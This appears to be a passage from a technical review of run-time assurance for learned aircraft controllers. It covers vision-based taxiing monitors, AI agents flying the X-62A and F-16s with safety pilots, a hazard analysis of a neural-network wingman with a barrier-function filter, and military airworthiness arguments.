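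The monitor did much better on images that the researchers had deliberately spoiled. With heavy noise or blur from poor focus, it missed no errors, but only because it rejected every image. Medium blur, like that of frosted glass, was harder. The network was wrong on 39 per cent of these images, and the monitor caught only about one in six of those errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems. The network was small and the monitors were kept simple, so better versions of both should improve these results.

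Part of the difficulty is that a network may handle a new runway perfectly and fail on an image much like its training data, so unfamiliarity is an unreliable sign of danger. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found a similar problem when they trained five versions of TaxiNet and treated disagreement among them as a warning. The five versions agreed on a wrong answer in some dangerous states and disagreed in some harmless ones near the centreline. The size of the network's error was also a poor guide to danger, because the steering corrected some large errors while some small ones led the aircraft off the runway.

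They therefore trained a detector on the outcome itself, using reachability analysis to label each training image by whether the aircraft would leave the runway from there. They then used further dangerous images that the detector had not seen to set its threshold so that it should catch at least 99.5 per cent of dangerous images. This guarantee holds only if new images come from the same conditions as those used to set the threshold.

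The test included two airports absent from the training data. At Newark, in clear evening weather, the detector missed 1.9 per cent of dangerous images, almost four times the target. At San Francisco, it missed only 0.1 per cent but classified just 72 per cent of all images correctly, mostly because of false alarms. The detector's misses were concentrated near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, and on a runway with yellow lines, which none of the training runways had.

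When the detector raised an alarm, the recovery controller reduced the speed by 0.01 metres per second per image. This cut the share of unsafe starting states from 25.75 to 14.83 per cent. The weak braking may explain much of the remaining unsafe share. At the 25 images per second that the system could process, the aircraft slows by only 0.25 metres per second squared, so from 5 metres per second it needs 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. With a 10-degree heading error, it drifts 8.7 metres sideways over that distance. The brakes in the invented example would stop it in about 6 metres, with a drift of 1.1 metres.

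Misses like those on the yellow lines are gaps in coverage even when the average detection rate is high, because the operating point of a camera-based system has to include what the camera sees. Suppose an airport has 200 places where the network fails, and the detector catches the failure at all but one of them. If the aircraft visits them equally often, the detector catches 99.5 per cent of failures, yet the aircraft leaves the runway every time it taxis through the remaining place. Checking more images per second would not help, because the detector would miss the failure in every image taken there. The designer has to exclude that place from the operating area or cover it with another monitor, such as one based on GPS.

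*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a check from satellite navigation to estimating an aircraft's position and attitude from images. The check, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, tests whether redundant measurements agree. The four corners of a runway give eight image coordinates, while position and attitude have only six unknowns. If no position and attitude fit all eight coordinates, at least one measurement is wrong. TaxiNet cannot be checked this way because it outputs only two numbers for two unknowns. It would have to output more, such as the positions of several points along the centreline. The check would still miss the error if all the points lay along the wrong painted line, because they would agree with one another.

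## AI agents flying fighter aircraft with a safety pilot

A fighter in flight cannot make itself safe by stopping, as a taxiing aircraft can, so when AI agents began to fly fighters, the US Air Force put a safety pilot on board to take over if necessary. Developers train these learned controllers mostly in simulation, much of it by reinforcement learning. Gray, the chief test pilot of the Air Force Test Pilot School, called them "completely unproven robots" in an interview with The Air Current.

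### What has flown

AI agents first flew the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later carried Guardrails, on 12 flights in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that the agents fought simulated opponents, both at close range and beyond visual range, and stayed inside their airspace. DARPA (2023), which ran the close-range part as its Air Combat Evolution programme, found no major problems but did find some differences between the flights and simulation.

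DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the programme had made 21 flights by September 2023, when an agent first flew against a human-piloted F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which is presumably their closing speed. The results of the dogfights are classified.

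The tests continued in 2024. That May, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the front seat while an agent flew. Neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*. Task & Purpose reports manoeuvres of up to 5 g.

In the 2023 dogfights, the two aircraft exchanged data throughout, so the agent did not have to find its opponent, according to The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*. In April 2026 tests without that data, an agent used an infrared sensor pod on the X-62A to track and intercept a T-38 jet trainer. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights but does not give the number of attempts.

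After the X-62A, which is one of a kind, the next step was to use a standard F-16. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying one fitted with a conversion kit, under a project called VENOM. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged and lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. The U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* dates the first flights of the modified aircraft to June and the first under AI control to July.

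### Limits, protections and takeovers

The X-62A had automatic protection long before AI flew it. A system proven in the late 1990s monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Gray told The Air Current that things still look bad at first and then slowly improve.

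Because the trips do not depend on how the agent works, the Air Force Research Laboratory's team could revise an agent and fly it again within hours without raising new airworthiness questions. This is the main benefit that was expected of the Simplex architecture, achieved here with a learned controller in a full-size jet. Gray says the school rated every AI flight test "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

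These accounts do not give the values of the 200 limits. *Autonomy for the World*, by the AI developer Shield AI, gives two limits for ending a dogfight: a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. It does not explain whether software or the crews enforced them. Pilots also found that the agent closed too aggressively for a gun shot, so engineers added a rule to its training that tied closing speed to range. Such a rule makes the behaviour less likely but, unlike a filter, cannot prevent it.

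King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* describes VENOM's plans to check in an F-16 simulator that no AI command could exceed the flight envelope or harm the pilot. The VENOM announcements do not give the limits, describe the mechanism that enforces them or mention whether Auto GCAS stays on while an agent is flying.

Two recent tests on the X-62A come closer to run-time assurance research. One tested "enhanced safety rules" for keeping autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, but Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports no results. In the other, agents evaded simulated missiles at the edge of the aircraft's permitted envelope while algorithms measured how closely the agents' behaviour matched the simulations (The Aviationist, 2026). A mismatch might give early warning of trouble, although the taxiing studies found that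 unfamiliarity was an unreliable sign of danger.

Test pilots never used the safety switch during the 2023 dogfights, according to Kohler. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that they never had to take control in the flights leading up to the dogfights either. But 21 flights without a takeover are consistent with a true takeover rate of up to 13 per cent of flights, at 95 per cent confidence.

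A pilot's takeover is also different from an automatic safety trip, and neither account gives the number of trips. The Lockheed Martin and VENOM announcements don't report the number of takeovers or trips. If no pilot had to take over, the flights are an encouraging sign about the agents but provide no evidence of how well a pilot can recover the aircraft from an agent.

### From a loss to a separation limit

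The published limits are mostly round numbers without a derivation. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) shows where such limits can come from. It analyses a hypothetical test, Have Leash, in which a neural network flies an X-62A or a Learjet into formation with a human-piloted lead aircraft.

The wingman has three layers of protection. A filter based on control barrier functions corrects commands that would lead to a collision or take the aircraft out of its airspace. An envelope protection monitor, called the safety trips on the X-62A, tracks quantities such as angle of attack, airspeed and load factor. The safety pilot backs up both systems.

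The analysis starts with the losses that the people responsible want to avoid and works back to the hazards that could cause them. The analysts then draw a diagram of every controller and signal. For each signal, they ask whether it could be unsafe to send it, not to send it, to send it too early or too late, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.

| Step | Result for the wingman |
|---|---|
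| Loss | A person dies or suffers an injury |
| Hazard | The aircraft violates minimum separation from another aircraft |
| Safety constraint | The aircraft must keep the minimum separation |
| Unsafe control action | The filter sends a necessary correction too late |
| Scenario | The filter's calculation overruns its time slot |
| Requirement | The filter must finish within part of each control cycle |

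The safety constraint becomes an inequality. With positions measured east (E), north (N) and up (U), and the subscripts W for the wingman and L for the lead,

√[(E_W − E_L)² + (N_W − N_L)² + (U_W − U_L)²] − ρ ≥ 0,

where ρ is the minimum safe distance. Hobbs and colleagues do not give ρ a value. It has to allow for the size of the aircraft, because the formula measures the distance between one reference point on each. Two 49-foot jets flying nose to tail would touch with their midpoints still 49 feet apart.

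The inequality defines S but not the recoverable region R, because the wingman also needs room to stop closing, as in the drone-following example. If ρ is 200 feet, and the wingman is closing at 50 feet per second and can reduce its closing speed by 10 feet per second every second, the correction must begin at a distance of at least 325 feet. Every tenth of a second that the filter is late adds 5 feet to that distance. The hazard analysis identifies the need for a time limit, and setting it requires a calculation like this.

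The analysis also showed that a check on the airspace boundary was missing. If the crew switched on the neural network too close to the boundary, the filter might not be able to keep the aircraft from crossing it. The team therefore required a check before each test that the wingman starts far enough from both the boundary and the lead, which in effect means that the flight has to begin inside R.

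### Soft constraints

Some conditions are dangerous only if they last. Crossing the lead's jet wash quickly may be harmless, but staying in it can damage the wingman or make it lose control. Hobbs and colleagues call limits on such conditions soft safety constraints. Developers use them as penalties in training, and the safety pilot watches for violations, but the filter does not enforce them.

Four limits govern the wingman's position and speed relative to the lead. Within 500 feet horizontally, the wingman should keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail and fly no higher than the lead, so that the safety pilot can see the other aircraft. Between 100 and 300 feet, it should close at less than 10 feet per second. It should also stay at least 50 feet from the path the lead has flown in the past minute, which is 5 nautical miles long at 300 knots.

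The gap between nose and tail is

horizontal distance × cos(aspect angle) − the lengths from each reference point to the lead's tail and the wingman's nose.

The aspect angle is zero when the wingman is directly behind the lead. If both lengths are 25 feet, a wingman 120 feet away at 30 degrees has a gap of 54 feet, which meets the constraint. At 45 degrees, the gap is only 35 feet, which violates it. The rule ignores altitude, so a wingman thousands of feet directly below the lead would also violate it. This is tolerable in a training penalty, but a filter that enforced the rule would cause constant nuisance activations.

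Because these limits are soft and the filter has no model of jet wash, the filter could steer the wingman into the wash while avoiding a collision and cause a loss of control. Hobbs and colleagues require the crew to know that the filter does not protect against this, and leave the safety pilot to decide when to intervene.

### When the safety function itself fails

If the neural network stops sending commands, the filter works from the last one it received. If the filter fails or cannot find a safe command, it sends an error signal to the control selector, which switches control to the safety pilot. The selector does the same if it receives nothing from the filter. If the lead's position is missing, the wingman alerts the crew and follows a contingency plan, such as holding its course, flying to a distant point or returning to base.

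Most of these branches end with the pilot taking over, so the pilot's access to the controls is critical. In the proposed design, the pilot's request to take over passes through the envelope protection monitor, which also triggers the automatic safety trips. A single undetected fault in the monitor could therefore block both the request and the trips. Hobbs and colleagues require the monitor to default to pilot control when it has a fault, but that helps only if some part of the system detects the fault.

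The layers can also interfere with each other. If the filter exceeds a load-factor limit while turning to avoid the lead aircraft, the envelope protection monitor will disconnect it and hand control to a pilot in the middle of the manoeuvre. The analysis therefore requires the filter to avoid the lead within the monitor's limits. This makes the recoverable region smaller, and the team leaves open how large a buffer the filter needs.

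### Why the analysis does not prove coverage

Examining every signal is a good way to find omissions. It led the team to add several feedback signals to the design and to require a warning if someone switches the filter back on when the aircraft is already too close to the lead. But the method uses a diagram and the analysts' knowledge, without equations for the aircraft, so it can establish that the filter must act in time but not the states from which it will succeed. It also provides no way to check whether the list of scenarios is complete.

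The assumptions for Have Leash exclude many difficult cases. The aircraft fly in daylight and good weather, within an altitude band that rules out hitting the ground, and the lead flies a planned manoeuvre. If other traffic comes close, the safety pilot takes over. The assumption about the lead does not hold in a dogfight, because the opponent tries to be unpredictable. Hobbs and colleagues describe their requirements as early work and leave designers to set the acceptable rates of missed and false interventions.

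### Meeting the military airworthiness criteria

A military aircraft also needs airworthiness certification. The Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (MIL-HDBK-516C) cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft and serve as guidance for each service's airworthiness authority. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) studied how a neural network with an optimisation-based filter could meet these criteria.

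The criteria implicitly assume that engineers can verify the control function directly, but run-time assurance moves much of that verification to the filter. A 2017 study by Dillsaver, Clark and Zhang had already shown that a switching design could satisfy the criteria for a simple adaptive controller. Filters needed a separate argument because their safety depends on the mathematics of barrier functions, not on a trusted backup controller.

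Rowanhill and colleagues examined sections 14 and 15 of the handbook and found that the usual methods of compliance would work for all but two of the relevant criteria.

| Criterion | Problem with a neural network | What the filter argument achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3.3, evaluating software to eliminate hazardous events | Nobody can check all of its behaviour for hazards | Partial compliance, for hazards that the filter's limits prevent |
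| 15.2.3, integration methodology | Nobody can verify the whole control function | Compliance, with no stated limitation |

For the wingman, the argument under 14.3.3 would cover collisions and airspace violations but not jet wash.

The argument is a tree of claims, and the top claim is that the combined system keeps the aircraft within its limits even when the network's command is unsafe. This requires that every command pass through the filter, that the filter find an answer in time, that the barrier functions be correct, and that a single command be able to satisfy all of them at once. For example, a wingman caught between the lead and the edge of its airspace may be able to avoid either one but have no command that avoids both.

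Rowanhill and colleagues count 51 pieces of evidence that the argument needs, although their breakdown by type adds up to 55. The largest group is 11 proofs and mathematical analyses. Others include simulation results, expert reviews, checks on simulation inputs, an analysis of computing time, and the hazard tables from a study like the one for Have Leash. No category covers flight testing, which seems a weakness because the Guardrails flights revealed a load-factor overshoot that was impossible according to the model.

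Even a complete set of evidence would leave two gaps. Rowanhill and colleagues did not have time to analyse sections 4 and 6, which cover systems and control behaviour and are therefore very important for a flight controller. Their safety claim also holds only while the network and filter remain in uninterrupted control, so a separate argument is needed that the pilot can recover the aircraft after a safety trip hands over control.

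### The safety pilot as recovery controller

The pilot's great advantage is that they can respond to problems nobody specified. A pilot can look out of the window and notice that the instruments are wrong, that another aircraft has entered the area, or that the agent is behaving strangely while staying within all its limits. The pilot's independent view is valuable because the filter and the agent use the same position reports. For a research programme with few flights and well-briefed crews, this is a strong reason to keep a person on board.

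The safety pilot's main weakness is the time needed to intervene. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, two aircraft cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. To turn an exact collision course into a 1,000-foot miss, one aircraft accelerating sideways at 5 g needs about 3.5 seconds, in which the two close by 6,200 feet. If the pilot takes two seconds to react, about what prepared pilots achieved in the earlier response studies, the danger has to be apparent when the aircraft are still roughly 9,700 feet apart. At that distance, a planned close pass may look much like a collision course. Safety in such a pass therefore depends largely on the agent's training, the shared position data and the other pilot.

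A learned controller can incapacitate the safety pilot, who serves as its recovery controller. Hobbs and colleagues consider a case in which the neural network stays within its safety limits but still impairs the pilot through physical stress. They require pilots to end the test early if they suspect impairment, but a pilot who suddenly loses consciousness cannot do so.

These tests prepare for aircraft with no pilot on board. In the U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*, Karlen, the Test Pilot School's commandant, called the X-62A "the bridge" to uncrewed combat aviation. The War Zone reports that the Air Force hopes to field its first uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2030, with people supervising from elsewhere. A remote supervisor could still authorise or cancel a mission, but would see less than a safety pilot and rely on a radio link that might fail.

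The filter and the automatic limits could carry over to uncrewed aircraft, but every fallback that relies on the safety pilot would need a verified replacement. After a safety trip, for example, an automatic controller would have to fly the aircraft home from any state the trip could leave it in. With no pilot on board, this controller could manoeuvre harder than a human body can withstand, but so could the agent, and flights with a safety pilot cannot test either beyond that limit.
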